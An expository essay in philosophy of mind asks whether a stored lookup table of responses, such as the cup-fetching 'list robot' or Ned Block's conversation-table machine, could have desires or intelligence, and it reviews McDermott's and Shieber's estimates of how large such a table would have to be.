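# Lookup tables, memorized routines and the flexible pursuit of goals

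## What is the difference between wanting something and running through a list of responses?

Much of what people and animals do makes sense once an observer knows what they want. But plenty of behaviour is useful without any desire behind it. The pupil of the eye narrows in bright light, which protects the retina, and nobody thinks the pupil wants to protect anything. Philosophers and psychologists have looked for a way to tell the pursuit of a goal from a mere reaction, and many have settled on flexibility, meaning that a creature that wants something will try another way to get it if the first fails.

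Flexible behaviour could, in principle, come from a list. Someone might write down in advance what to do in each situation and build a machine that only finds the right entry and carries it out. Engineers call such a list a lookup table. Whether such a machine could want anything is a puzzle in the philosophy of mind. The puzzle now bears on large language models, the programs behind chatbots, because answers that look improvised may consist partly of learned patterns triggered by familiar cues.

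### Desire as a disposition to act

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), the most widely held account of desire is the action-based theory, on which to desire something is to be disposed to act in certain ways. A disposition is a tendency that may never show itself. A wine glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if someone did. Similarly, a person can crave a mango when there are none in the house and the shop is too far away. On this theory, the craving consists in what the person would do if getting a mango were easier. Rival theories tie desire to pleasure, to seeing a thing as good, to attention or to learning from reward.

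Robert Stalnaker stated the action-based theory concisely in *Inquiry* (1984), in a passage that Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 02* (2018) reproduces. He wrote that to desire that something be so is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to make it so if all one's beliefs were true. For example, someone who wants coffee and wrongly believes that the blue tin holds coffee will reach for the blue tin. The act still expresses the desire because it would produce coffee if the belief were true. Michael Smith defended a similar view in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). Holton's *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* (2009) summarizes that view as treating a desire as a bundle of dispositions to act in certain ways given certain beliefs. Grant and Phillips-Brown's *Getting what you want* collects several related views and relies on a cautious version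 that does not assume that desires simply are dispositions.

If the theory defines wanting as a disposition to act and leaves out belief, it counts far too many things as wants. A woman who stutters is disposed to stutter, but she does not want to. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses her case to explain why philosophers commonly prefer the version that includes belief: her stuttering is a tic, and no belief about what it will achieve guides it.

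Requiring a belief does little to separate desires from reflexes, though, when the thing in question cannot tell anyone what it believes. An observer could say that a thermostat wants a warm room and believes the room is cold, and could then predict when the heating will come on. The observer could find a suitable desire and belief for a knee under a doctor's hammer, or for any other reflex. The essay *Folk-Psychological Explanations* proposes attributing a goal only where it ties together a set of actions that no single mechanical generalisation covers. One mechanical account already covers everything the thermostat does, so talk of its goals adds nothing and should be dropped.

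Human cases can raise the same worry. Atheist Ethicist repeats an example from the philosopher Graham Oddie, in which a demon plants a chip in a man's brain that makes him turn on any radio within reach that he believes he can turn on. His disposition depends on his beliefs, but does he want the radios on? Holton describes a similar compulsive, who gets no pleasure from any of it, and asks whether desire has to involve some pleasure, at least in anticipation. As far as the story goes, the man with the chip also responds to only one kind of occasion with one kind of act, and does not cross the street to find a radio or buy batteries for a dead one.

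### The fixed end and the varying means

William James gave the classic statement of this difference in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings sprinkled near a magnet fly to it, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card for ever, even though a short detour would bring them to the metal. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing stands between them, but if there is a wall, he climbs it or finds another way round. The filings' path is fixed, so whether it leads to the magnet is an accident, while Romeo keeps the same end and changes his path to reach it. James took the pursuit of future ends and the choice of means to them as the mark of mind in behaviour.

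Means-variability, which biologists and philosophers of biology often call plasticity, is reaching the same end by different actions when circumstances differ. Okasha (2022) recounts in *Goal Attributions in Biology* that the philosopher Ernest Nagel made it one of two essential features of goal-directed systems, along with persistence, the tendency to stay on course despite outside disturbances. Nagel thought the regulation of water in human blood was goal-directed, since the body holds the level at about 90 per cent through many compensating adjustments, but that the knee reflex was not. Nobody wants their blood to be 90 per cent water in the way that Romeo wants Juliet, so means-variability is not enough for desire. At most, desire requires it, or it is good evidence that a desire is present.

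James also reported an experiment that shows how the test works in a laboratory and where it might fail. If acid is put on a headless frog's right knee, the right foot wipes it off. If that foot is amputated, the frog will often use the left one. Two nineteenth-century writers, Pflüger and Lewes, argued that no mere mechanism would do this. They pointed out that pulling a shotgun's right trigger never fires the left barrel just because the right one is empty. James declined to say whether they had reasoned well. One reply is that a gunsmith could add a linkage that fires the left barrel whenever the right one fails. Similarly, a stored second response, triggered by the failure of the first, would produce the frog's behavior.

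Writers on the mind have usually chosen a wasp as the opposite of Romeo. A female digger wasp of the genus *Sphex* paralyses a cricket, drags it to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance, goes in alone, then comes out and pulls it inside. In the popular story, an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches while she is below. She drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again, and she will do this forty times without ever pulling the cricket straight in. The engineer Dean Wooldridge told the story this way in 1963 and compared her behaviour to a set of computer subroutines. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the passage famous, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for behaviour that looks clever but is mechanical.

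Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the tale to its origins and found that the observations are much messier. The forty repetitions come from the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published them in 1879. Fabre also reported a second colony of the same species in which the wasps took the cricket directly in after two or three rounds. The American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham saw another species do so after four to seven rounds. Wooldridge probably took the story from a book that mentions the Peckhams' result in the same paragraph, but he left that result out. In the most systematic trial, which Jane Brockmann published in 1985, 12 of 31 wasps repeated the visit all 15 times, 10 pulled the prey in before then, 5 gave up looking for it, and 4 did not finish for other reasons. The visit may also serve a purpose, since some digger wasps use the trip inside to turn round.

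Keijzer is mostly interested in why people keep retelling the neat version of the wasp story. The corrected record matters to the question of desire because it undermines the clean division between flexible minds and rigid machines. The same wasp can be rigid at one step and flexible at the next. The cricket test is still sensible, because the experimenter keeps the goal the same, changes the circumstances and watches whether the means change too.

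### Two robots and a cup

A robot is a clearer case than a wasp or a frog, because its builder knows exactly what is inside it. One such robot is in a hall and has to fetch a cup from a table in the kitchen. Three doors lead to the kitchen. The route through door A is the shortest, followed by B and then C. The robot cannot open a shut door. Each door is either open or shut, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible situations.

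One version, the map robot, stores a map of the rooms, doors and cup. At the start of a run, its sensors register which doors are open. The program removes the shut doors from the map, traces every remaining route to the cup, compares their lengths and sends the robot along the shortest. If no route remains, the robot waits. A system that chooses its actions by searching through their predicted results is a planner.

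The list robot has the same wheels, gripper and sensors, but no map. Its memory holds eight rows, each pairing one arrangement of the doors with a complete series of motor commands: roll forward a set number of metres, turn, roll again, close the gripper, come back. The program matches the sensor reading to a row and runs that row's commands without comparing routes.

| Door A | Door B | Door C | What both robots do |
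|---|---|---|---|
| open | open | open | fetch the cup through A |
| open | open | shut | fetch the cup through A |
| open | shut | open | fetch the cup through A |
| open | shut | shut | fetch the cup through A |
| shut | open | open | fetch the cup through B |
| shut | open | shut | fetch the cup through B |
| shut | shut | open | fetch the cup through C |
| shut | shut | shut | wait |

If they also set off after the same delay, nobody watching from the hall could tell them apart. They have the same policy, meaning a rule that assigns an action to each situation, however it is implemented. Both do what Romeo does, going round by door B if door A is shut, and by door C if B is shut too.

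Now a builder adds a fourth door, D, at the end of a route longer than any of the others, so there are sixteen situations instead of eight. Someone puts D on the map robot's map and gives it a sensor for the new door, but leaves the list robot as it was. The two robots still behave alike in fifteen of the sixteen situations. When A, B and C are shut and D is open, the map robot drives through D and comes back with the cup, while the list robot waits in the hall. An owner who never left D as the only open door would never see the difference. (If D had been on the shortest route, the robots would have behaved differently in all eight situations where it was open, though the list robot would still have fetched the cup in seven of them.) The map robot would also have waited if nobody had put D on its map.

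If the cup in the three-door example is moved from the table to a shelf, the map needs one correction, and every route the program finds then ends at the shelf. The list robot still drives to the table and closes its gripper on nothing in all seven situations where at least one door is open. Fixing it means rewriting seven rows. If someone corrected only the four rows for door A, the robot would go to the shelf when A is open, but to the empty table when A is closed and another door is open.

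These changes reveal two properties that are easy to confuse. One is counterfactual breadth, the range of situations, actual and merely possible, in which a system would act in a way that serves the end. If door A is shut one morning and the other two are open, both robots go through B, but their breadth also depends on what they would have done if the doors had been arranged differently. As long as only the three doors can change, the two robots have exactly the same breadth. Once the cup can move and new doors can appear, the map robot has more, provided its map stays up to date. A longer list would give the other robot the same breadth again. Sixteen rows would cover a fourth door, and 160 would cover both the fourth door and ten possible places for the cup.

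Online means-end computation is working out, at the time of action, which available act would lead to the end. The map robot does this on every run, but the list robot never does, however many rows it has. Whoever wrote the rows may have worked everything out, but they did so before the robot moved. Online computation is therefore different from breadth, which concerns what a system would do rather than how it comes to do it.

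In people and animals the two usually seem to go together, which may be why flexibility looked like a good mark of desire. In the house with three doors, one occurs without the other, and it is unclear what the action-based theory implies about that case. Ned Block notes in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that a disposition is, to a first approximation, a set of conditionals that pair inputs with outputs. The list robot's memory is such a set, written out. If the right dispositions are enough for desire, it is hard to see what the list robot lacks. Yet anyone who looks inside the robot will be tempted to class its responses with reflexes. On the standard distinction that Butterfill describes in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, learned responses to stimuli also belong with reflexes, because associations explain them without appeal to the agent's reasons.

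The theory refers to beliefs, and the map robot has something like a belief about where the cup is, while the list robot apparently does not. But this difference doesn't help the theory if a belief is itself a matter of how a system would behave, because then both robots have the same beliefs. The proposal in *Folk-Psychological Explanations* has a similar problem. It requires that the system act because it thought its action was the way to get the goal, and the dispute is about whether the list robot thinks anything of the kind. Some philosophers hold that breadth is enough, and others that the means must be worked out on the spot. James's test cannot decide between them, because it depends only on what the robots do when the doors change, and both robots pass.

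## Can a stored list of responses behave exactly like someone with goals?

The list robot uses eight rows to run one errand. In 1956 the mathematician Claude Shannon and the computer scientist John McCarthy imagined a far larger list that could keep up its side of any conversation. They meant it as an objection to a proposal Alan Turing had made six years earlier. *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) replaced the question of whether machines can think with a game. An interrogator types questions to a hidden computer and a hidden person and tries to tell which is which. A machine that fools interrogators often enough passes what people now call the Turing test.

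Shannon and McCarthy objected that a designer could in principle store a response for every possible input. The machine would look up the latest remark, together with everything that came before it, in a kind of dictionary and give the answer listed there. With a suitable dictionary it would pass, yet hardly anyone would call this thinking. Unlike the list robot, which always does the same thing when the doors are the same, a table that covers whole histories can give a different answer when someone repeats a question, so it can seem to remember, or to lose patience.

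They made the remark in the preface to *Automata Studies*, a collection they edited. The same volume contains James Culbertson's "Some Uneconomical Robots", which is about moving machines rather than typed answers. Culbertson described robots made of nerve-like elements. A designer who could use as many elements as he needed could give such a robot any behaviour he could specify.

Jack Copeland, in his introduction to a reprint of Turing's paper, notes that several philosophers later rediscovered the objection and that Ned Block usually gets the credit. Block's machine is now nicknamed Blockhead. Copeland also thinks the objection fails against Turing, who offered a criterion for thinking and said elsewhere that he was not trying to define it. Block's argument doesn't depend on what Turing meant, however, because Block himself formulated the definition he attacks.

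### Block's definition and Block's machine

Block uses "intelligence" to mean having thought or reason at all, rather than being cleverer than someone else. He wants the best behavioural definition of it, so that its failure can't be blamed on poor wording. He first removes the human judge from the definition, because judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum's program ELIZA, about two hundred lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by picking out key words. If someone typed a sentence containing "father", the program might ask what else came to mind about their father. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Block therefore assumes, for the sake of argument, that a sensible reply can be defined without circularity and without relying on a judge.

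He also replaces dispositions with capacities, because someone who is paralysed, or who thinks it wiser to play dumb, is not disposed to reply sensibly but still has the capacity to. His final definition applies counterfactual breadth to conversation: intelligence is the capacity to produce a sensible sequence of verbal responses to any sequence of verbal stimuli.

Block then describes a machine that fits the definition. Take every sequence of sentences that people could type in an hour. There are only finitely many, since a keyboard has finitely many keys. Most are rubbish, but some read as a conversation in which one party, say the one who types every second sentence, always makes a reasonable contribution. The other party can say anything at all. Block calls these sequences sensible strings, and he imagines a large and clever team writing them all down. (Nobody could really do it, but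 Block holds that his argument needs only a logically possible machine.)

If the interrogator types "Tea or coffee?", the machine searches its list for all the strings that begin with that sentence, picks one at random and types its second sentence, which might be "Coffee, please." If the interrogator then types "Milk?", the machine keeps only the strings that begin with those three sentences, picks one and types its fourth, perhaps "No, I take it black." No part of the machine specifically records drinks, but it never answers as though it had forgotten its order, because the list excludes strings in which the speaker forgets for no reason.

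Block calls this machine a string-searcher and also describes a tidier one, the tree-searcher. The programmers store one reply to each possible opening remark. Each reply then branches into every remark that could come next, again with one reply each, and so on. To keep the replies coherent, the programmers might imagine a particular person giving them. Block suggests his Aunt Bertha.

Block concludes that a machine answering from a stored list has "the intelligence of a toaster". The machine still has the capacity for sensible replies that the definition requires, so that capacity is not enough for intelligence, and whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Block calls this doctrine psychologism. He admits a small gap in the argument. He defines psychologism in terms of two systems with exactly the same actual and potential behaviour, but a machine can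 reply sensibly without replying as any real person would. To close the gap, he lets the programmers work from a psychological or physiological theory of Bertha, the person the machine imitates, that predicts exactly what she would say.

The capacity to give sensible replies belongs to Block's machine in a way that it doesn't belong to a two-way radio with an intelligent person at the other end. The radio gives sensible replies only because that person hears each question. Block's programmers don't hear the questions, and the machine would reply just as well if they had all died before the interrogator sat down.

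Block thinks a designed machine could have intelligence of its own. If engineers built in general methods of learning and solving problems, he says, the resulting intelligence would be the machine's, just as a child's intelligence is the child's own however hard the parents worked at it. But when the string-searcher makes a clever pun, a programmer has already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. In a footnote, Block attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its elementary processing rather than to this borrowing, since the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come together by cosmic accident.

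He does not say what richer processing would consist of. He points out that if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive, one could reject it without having a theory of life. He also does not require other minds to work as human minds do. He imagines Martians who trade with humans and write for their journals, but whose psychology turns out to be quite different, and he says it would be crude chauvinism to call them unintelligent for that reason.

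Block doubts that computing responses at the time is enough for intelligence. He describes a robot that calculates the path of every particle in a person's body and so does whatever that person would do. He thinks the robot is arguably unintelligent, since it is only computing trajectories when the person would be doing philosophy, though he concedes that he has barely argued for this. He rules out looking up stored responses as a way of producing intelligent behaviour, but leaves open which other ways are good enough.

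### Has Block only changed the meaning of a word?

People ordinarily judge intelligence by what someone can do, so one complaint is that Block, by adding a condition about the inside of the system, is merely recommending a new use of the word. He replies with a chess story he had heard was true. Jones plays two grandmasters at once, with black against the first and white against the second. He copies the first grandmaster's opening move in his game against the second, uses the second's reply against the first, and continues this way. He seems brilliant until somebody discovers the method, which he got from a comic book. People who then change their minds about Jones still mean the same thing by "intelligent". They already knew that a performance can mislead if it only echoes someone else's intelligence.

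The story probably doesn't support as much as Block needs. Jones relies on two live grandmasters, much as the radio relies on the person at the other end, and he would lose if he had to play one of them alone. A behaviourist, who holds that having a mind depends on how one behaves or would behave, can therefore say that Jones never had the capacity to play well and that a further test would have revealed this. But no test within the hour would reveal such a gap in the string-searcher, so Block still needs readers to agree that the machine is unintelligent even though it has the whole capacity.

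His other reply borrows from Hilary Putnam's work on words for natural kinds. A chemist can discover that something that looks like gold in every ordinary way isn't gold, without redefining "gold". If "intelligence" works the same way, it refers to whatever kind of processing lies behind the familiar cases. This reply won't persuade someone who thinks that words for the mind are not much like words for metals.

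Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, accepts that Block's machine is unintelligent but rejects Block's explanation. He attributes its lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour, not its processing, and concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. When Marshall, in *Turing Tests, Chinese Rooms, Sherlock Holmes, Wittgensteinian Vagueness and Descartes*, asked him to explain, Ben-Yami said we know the machine is unintelligent because it can only reproduce answers that others gave it in advance. If they had given it stupid answers, its replies would have been stupid. In his view, the interrogator is fooled only because they don't know what the machine can do with language.

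Ben-Yami is surely right that someone who isn't an engineer could learn this by talking to the programmers. But Block compares systems by what they would do if their stimuli were different, whereas Ben-Yami imagines different answers in the memory, and a machine with different answers is a different machine. Many people would also talk nonsense if their teachers had taught them nothing else. A person might eventually notice the nonsense and reject it, but the table can appear to do the same if it contains conversations in which the speaker takes back a mistake. And in the version that came together by accident, nobody gave the machine its answers. Ben-Yami's only remaining objection is that the machine retrieves whatever is in its memory, which is a fact about its processing.

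The table's behaviour differs from a person's in one obvious way, since the table runs out of responses when the hour is up. Block answers that programmers could in principle write a table for a test of any fixed length, and that no human could get through a test lasting five hundred years.

The argument was still in use in 2026. In February, Leiter Reports' *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* invited comments on an article in which the philosophers Eddy Chen and David Danks and two colleagues answered yes. The article informally defines general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. One commenter objected that a large enough look-up table could do any such task that involves only a keyboard, and concluded that it is fair to ask how an output came about, just as a shopper who learns that there is a lot of imitation fruit around should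 stop trusting a quick glance. Asking how the output came about is necessary because the table is a counterexample to the definition whether or not language models resemble it, so it cannot show by itself that they lack intelligence.

*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) proposes a score that falls as a lookup table gets longer and is practically zero for Block's machine. Rapaport (2026) tries to avoid judging whether the table is intelligent, siding with Turing and arguing that what intelligence "really is" matters less than whether people take a language model to be intelligent.

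### From typed answers to a cup of tea

People show what they want mostly through their actions, and a teletype can only exchange text. Block extends his argument to a robot, which must also respond to light and sound. Programmers can list typed sentences, but they can't list every value of a signal that varies continuously, as light and sound seem to. Block suggests imagining a film over a person's sense organs that rounds off every signal, so that 0.111 becomes 0.11. He claims that if the rounding were fine enough, it would not change the person's mind or behaviour.

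He puts more weight on another example. Suppose Martians' eyes transmit pictures made of black and white dots, as in a newspaper photograph. That alone would be no reason to call the Martians mindless. A grid of four dots allows only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 pictures, and two pictures in succession allow 16 × 16 = 256 sequences. A realistic grid allows an astronomical number of sequences, but the number is finite for any finite stretch of time. Programmers could therefore pair each history of stimulation with a movement, as they paired each conversation with a reply. The robot would then act in every possible situation just as an intelligent person would.

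Such a robot would fetch cups much better than the list robot because its rows would include the results of its own movements. If it reached for the cup and its gripper closed on nothing, the row for that history could send it to look on the shelf. With Aunt Bertha's rows in its memory, it would make tea, boiling the water in a saucepan if the kettle was broken and going next door if there was no milk. It would pass James's test about as well as Romeo does.

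Block's paper is about intelligence, and he thought that behaviourist accounts of desire had already failed for a simpler reason, which he credits to Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach. What a desire leads someone to do depends on his beliefs and his other desires. A man who wants an ice-cream cone will not grasp one held out to him if he thinks it is a tube of axle grease offered as a joke, and he may refuse it because he doesn't want to owe anyone a favour. Wanting a cone therefore can't just be a disposition to grasp one when it is offered. A true definition would have to mention the man's beliefs and other desires, so it would explain one mental state by means of others.

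Block avoided this objection for intelligence by appealing to capacities. That doesn't work for desire, because anyone with a working arm has the capacity to grasp an ice-cream cone, including people who hate ice cream.

### Do action-based theories escape?

Action-based theories can explain the axle grease case because Stalnaker's formula takes account of what the man believes. If his belief about the grease were true, grasping the tube would not get him any ice cream, so the theory does not predict that he will grasp it. The favour is harder to explain. Schlosser (2020), in *Why Behaviorism and Anti-Representationalism Are Untenable*, describes how one disposition can mask another. For example, too much coffee can keep a tired man awake although he is still disposed to fall asleep when tired. Similarly, the man may be disposed to take the cone, but a stronger disposition to avoid debts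 prevents him.

The circularity is harder to remove. Stalnaker explains belief in turn as a disposition to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if the belief were true, so each notion depends on the other. For example, someone who reaches for a blue tin may want coffee and believe the tin holds coffee, or want tea and believe it holds tea. The two definitions together allow both readings.

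One way out is to assign all of a person's beliefs and desires together, choosing the set that makes best sense of everything she would do. If she would put the tin back on reading the word "tea" on its lid, that counts as evidence that she wants coffee. This approach doesn't define each desire separately, but behaviour is still the only evidence for the whole set. A theorist who accepts it has no grounds for denying that the robot with Bertha's rows has desires, since it would do everything Bertha would do.

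The other way out refers to states inside the person. Schlosser explains the standard technique, which the philosopher David Lewis was the first to use for mental states. It replaces every mental word in the theory with a variable, producing what logicians call a Ramsey sentence. For the tin, a rough version would go like this. There is a state *x* and a state *y* such that a morning without coffee tends to cause *x*, the sight of coffee going into the blue tin tends to cause *y*, the two together tend to cause reaching for the tin, and the news that the tin is empty tends to remove *y* but not *x*. If R(*x*, *y*) stands for that whole list of causes and effects, then

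S wants coffee if and only if ∃*x*∃*y* (R(*x*, *y*) and S is in *x*).

The symbol ∃ means "there is". Neither "want" nor "believe" appears on the right-hand side, so the definition is no longer circular. A real definition would have to include many more states.

Functionalists, who identify mental states by their causes and effects, have long used this method. Schlosser argues that behaviourists can use it too, provided they let *x* and *y* stand for the inner bases of dispositions, as the molecular structure of a glass is the basis of its fragility. What happens inside the robot then matters again. When a person hears that the tin is empty, we would expect something in her to go and something else to stay and send her to the shop. In the robot, the news only moves the search to another branch. A defender could let *x* be the property of being at any of the countless places in the tree from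 which the robot goes on to look for coffee. But it is far from clear that this property causes anything, since the particular row the robot reads already causes each movement.

Action-based theories can answer Chisholm and Geach's objection by appealing to the pattern of behaviour alone, but they then imply that the robot with the lookup table has desires. They probably avoid that implication if they appeal instead to inner states with the right causes and effects.

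Even using the word "act" involves a choice of this kind. In a later essay, Block remarks that the motions of throwing could be a dance to get ants off if they had a different mental cause. The robot acts as much as Bertha does if any movement counts as an act. But if an act is a movement with a mental cause, a theorist has to find out whether the robot has any mental states before saying that it acts.

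If the machine is unintelligent, and intelligence is just having thought or reason, perhaps the machine has no desires either. Block seems to assume so, since he says in a footnote that it has no mental states, but he gives no separate argument for that. He also mentions a plausible view on which intelligence consists in having beliefs and desires that change one another in certain ways. On that view, something could have a few desires and still be unintelligent because they did not interact properly.

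The point that the machine only echoes its programmers' intelligence doesn't carry over well to desire either. One of the programmers thought of any pun the machine makes, but perhaps nobody ever wanted the tea it asks for, because the programmers only wanted to write a convincing Bertha. Block's footnote about elementary processing does carry over, but people who think breadth is enough for desire will deny that elementary processing matters.

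### Which beliefs and desires would the table have?

Anyone who holds that the right behaviour is enough for having goals should be able to say what these machines want. On one account, the list robot wants the cup to be in the hall, and believes that the cup is on the kitchen table and that certain doors are open. If someone moved the cup to the shelf, the robot would go on believing that the cup was on the table, however often its gripper came back empty. On an equally good account, the robot wants to close its gripper over the table and bring it back, and has no beliefs about cups. We can't tell from the eight rows in its list which account is right.

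Bertha's table produces much more behaviour from which to infer beliefs and desires. It would have to want tea, believe that the kettle was broken and find its nephew's questions silly. Many of these beliefs would be false, because the machine has no nephew, but Stalnaker's formula allows for false beliefs.

If behaviour determines what the machine wants, then it wants what Bertha wants, rather than wanting to pass for her as an actor might. An actor would drop the part if he had a good enough reason, but the table contains only Bertha's responses. Block also imagines a person with a photographic memory who recites brilliant philosophical replies written by others. That person may well have a desire like the actor's, since he wants to look clever and thinks that recitation will do it.

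If the string-searcher's list contains every sensible string, and not just Bertha's, then nothing settles its answer to "Tea or coffee?" until it picks a string at random. If it picks one with "Coffee, please", it talks for the rest of the hour like someone who wanted coffee all along. In another run it might want tea, or be a sailor who hates both. A theorist could say that it acquires its desires as it goes along, but then "Coffee, please" did not express a desire it already had. The tree-searcher stores only one reply to each remark, so if it asks for coffee, it was already disposed to do so. On a purely behavioural theory, it would therefore have wanted coffee before anyone asked, while the string-searcher would not, even though Block thinks the two machines are equally stupid.

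## How large must the list be, and what does its size prove?

The tree-searcher would need much less memory than the string-searcher, but still an enormous amount. The list robot has the same problem on a small scale, because every extra door doubles the number of rows in its list. Ten doors need 1,024 rows, and three hundred would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth is exponential, and computer scientists call its effect on lists and searches combinatorial explosion.

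Block's argument doesn't require that anyone could build his machine, though people often object that nobody could. But anyone who suspects that a real animal or program works from a list will want to know whether the list could fit inside it.

### Counting the conversations

Block himself raised the objection about the list's size and estimated how large it would be. The psychologist George Miller had estimated that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences twenty words long. Block supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, admitting that the figure was arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains about a hundred sentences. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible strings. If the two parties take turns, only fifty of the hundred sentences are the interrogator's, so a tree with a single reply to each would end in 10⁷⁵⁰ branches. Such a tree is vastly smaller than the full list but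 still far too large to build.

These figures leave out interrogators who type nonsense, though the machine must have an answer for them too. McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, let the judge type up to 500 characters per turn. With 95 characters to choose from, there are about 7 × 10⁹⁸⁸ possible inputs at each turn, nearly all of them gibberish. He then limited the judge to the 10,000 most common words, plus a few invented ones and a little punctuation. That leaves 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ inputs, by what he calls an extremely crude estimate. The observable universe has a volume of only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ Planck volumes, cubes roughly 10⁻³⁵ metres across, so the branches for a single turn would not fit in it even if each took up only one Planck volume. For an hour with fifty exchanges, McDermott gives a total of about 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, but fifty turns with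 10³⁶⁷ inputs each give 10¹⁸³⁵⁰.

Block thought that programmers might be able to shrink the table by restricting the test to Basic English, which has 850 words, by imitating someone who rambles and loses the thread, or by combining a few trees with the sort of tricks that ELIZA used. McDermott replies that such tricks change what kind of machine it is. Suppose the judge says "My name is Pradeep" and asks for the name later. A pure table needs a separate branch for every name the judge might give. A program that can copy the name into a storage slot needs only one branch, but it is now keeping track of something the judge told it, so it is less obvious that it only looks things up. Nobody has shown how to make the table fit into the universe without adding a great many such devices, and McDermott thinks that anyone who made it fit would have had to do serious research in artificial intelligence.

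The table that controls a robot matters most for desire, and it is even larger. A grid of 100 by 100 black and white dots allows 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, different pictures, so one glance at the kitchen has more possible results than Block's whole hour of conversation. The programmers could leave out impossible sequences, such as a cup turning into a cloud, but McDermott points out that they would then need to know the physics of everything near the robot, perhaps including any aircraft loud enough for the robot to mention.

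### How long could a memorizing machine last?

Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test–Passing Memorizing Machines*, approached the matter from the other end. He took the largest store that physics might allow and worked out how long a conversation it could cover. If speech carries β bits of information a second, where a bit is one yes-or-no choice, then *t* seconds of it allow 2^(β*t*) different conversations. A machine that needs at least one bit of memory for each must run out when that number reaches its capacity. Taking logarithms gives

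*t* = log₂(α*r*³) / (*k*β).

Here *r* is the radius of the store in light-seconds (the distance light travels in a second). The storage density α, in bits per cubic light-second, already includes the 4π/3 from the formula for the volume of a sphere, so the store's capacity is α*r*³. For β, Shieber uses 5 bits a word at 200 words a minute, or 16.7 bits a second. The number of one-way trips signals must make between the judge and the edge of the store is *k*. The time *t* is the length of the whole test when *k* = 1, and the time available for each trip when *k* is larger.

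Shieber first assumes a store as big as the universe, with a radius of 2.2 × 10¹⁷ light-seconds and one bit in every Planck volume. Its capacity is about 4.9 × 10¹⁸³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of that number is about 610, and dividing by 16.7 gives 36.6 seconds.

The 36.6-second limit is still too high, because light would take billions of years to cross the store. In 36.6 seconds a signal can travel only 36.6 light-seconds, and a store of about that radius can cover only 27.2 seconds of talk. A signal travels less far in 27.2 seconds, so the store has to be smaller still. After a few repetitions of this calculation, the limit converges to 27.1 seconds.

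| Store | Longest test |
|---|---|
| Size of the universe, ignoring travel time | 36.6 seconds |
| The same, if the universe were ten times older | 37.2 seconds |
| As far as a signal can travel during the test | 27.1 seconds |
| Size of the Earth | 25.2 seconds |
| One mile in radius | 23.1 seconds |
| One mile in radius, a terabit per cubic centimetre | 5.6 seconds |

The times vary so little because doubling the store adds only one to the logarithm, which lengthens the test by 0.06 seconds. Even a large error in the store's size therefore has little effect. Shieber's calculation uses 1.6 × 10³⁵ Planck lengths in a metre, when there are about 6.2 × 10³⁴. This makes the store about eighteen times too large but adds only a quarter of a second to the test. The formula also counts everything that both parties say, although a tree-searcher has to branch only on the judge's remarks, so the real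 limits might be about twice as long. For an hour-long test, the formula gives a store of about 10¹⁸⁰⁶² bits, which happens to be close to the total from McDermott's factors.

In *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, Shieber (2007) rounded the capacity of the universe up to 10²⁰⁰ bits and still found that a lookup table could cover less than a minute of conversation. He noted that even 10¹²⁰⁰ bits would not cover five minutes. By 2014 he had concluded that the limit was too short for anything worth calling a Turing test, and that the objection from memorizing machines therefore failed.

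### Can an impossible machine refute a theory?

Block's main reply is that the behaviourist is defining intelligence, and a definition of intelligence fails if something unintelligent could satisfy it, even if no such thing ever exists.

Block adds that the machine might be physically possible. If matter somewhere is infinitely divisible, the tapes might fit inside a head, and creatures the size of electrons might write them. Shieber answers with the holographic principle, a result from the study of quantum gravity. It says that a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, however finely matter divides, and it lowers the limit of 27 seconds to about 18. Block also argues that the laws his machine breaks are laws of physics, and that people with ordinary human minds could exist in a world where those laws were different. If intelligence is a matter of psychology, he thinks,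 the machine would still be a counterexample in that world. In his 2007 paper, Shieber concedes that Block is right in principle.

Daniel Dennett had suggested a fix at a conference in 1978, in response to an early version of Block's paper. The definition could require a machine to produce its sensible replies in a way that "averts exponential explosion of search". Block says that this concedes his point, because the definition now mentions how the machine works inside. He also questions what "averts" means. If it means putting the explosion off for long enough, a cleverly shortened table might count as intelligent. If it means avoiding the explosion however long the task becomes, people might not count, because human thinking may also rely on methods whose workload multiplies at every step, and may succeed only because everyday problems are short.

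Block calls the added condition ad hoc as well, since it seems designed to exclude a single awkward case. It doesn't exclude his robot that computes the paths of particles, because that robot solves the same equations over and over and its work need not explode. (Block later told Shieber that his remarks about machines that simulate a person went too far.)

Shieber defends a version of the condition that avoids most of this. In Block's machine, memory grows exponentially but search time does not. He denies that banning exponential memory is ad hoc, because the ban is just an exact way of requiring that the machine has not memorized its replies. He then turns the ban into a requirement that the test be at least as long as the logarithm of the machine's storage capacity. People meet this requirement easily, since someone whose brain stored as many as 10²⁰ bits would have to converse sensibly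 for only about four seconds. A full table can't meet it, and the physical limits show that any such table would fail before long.

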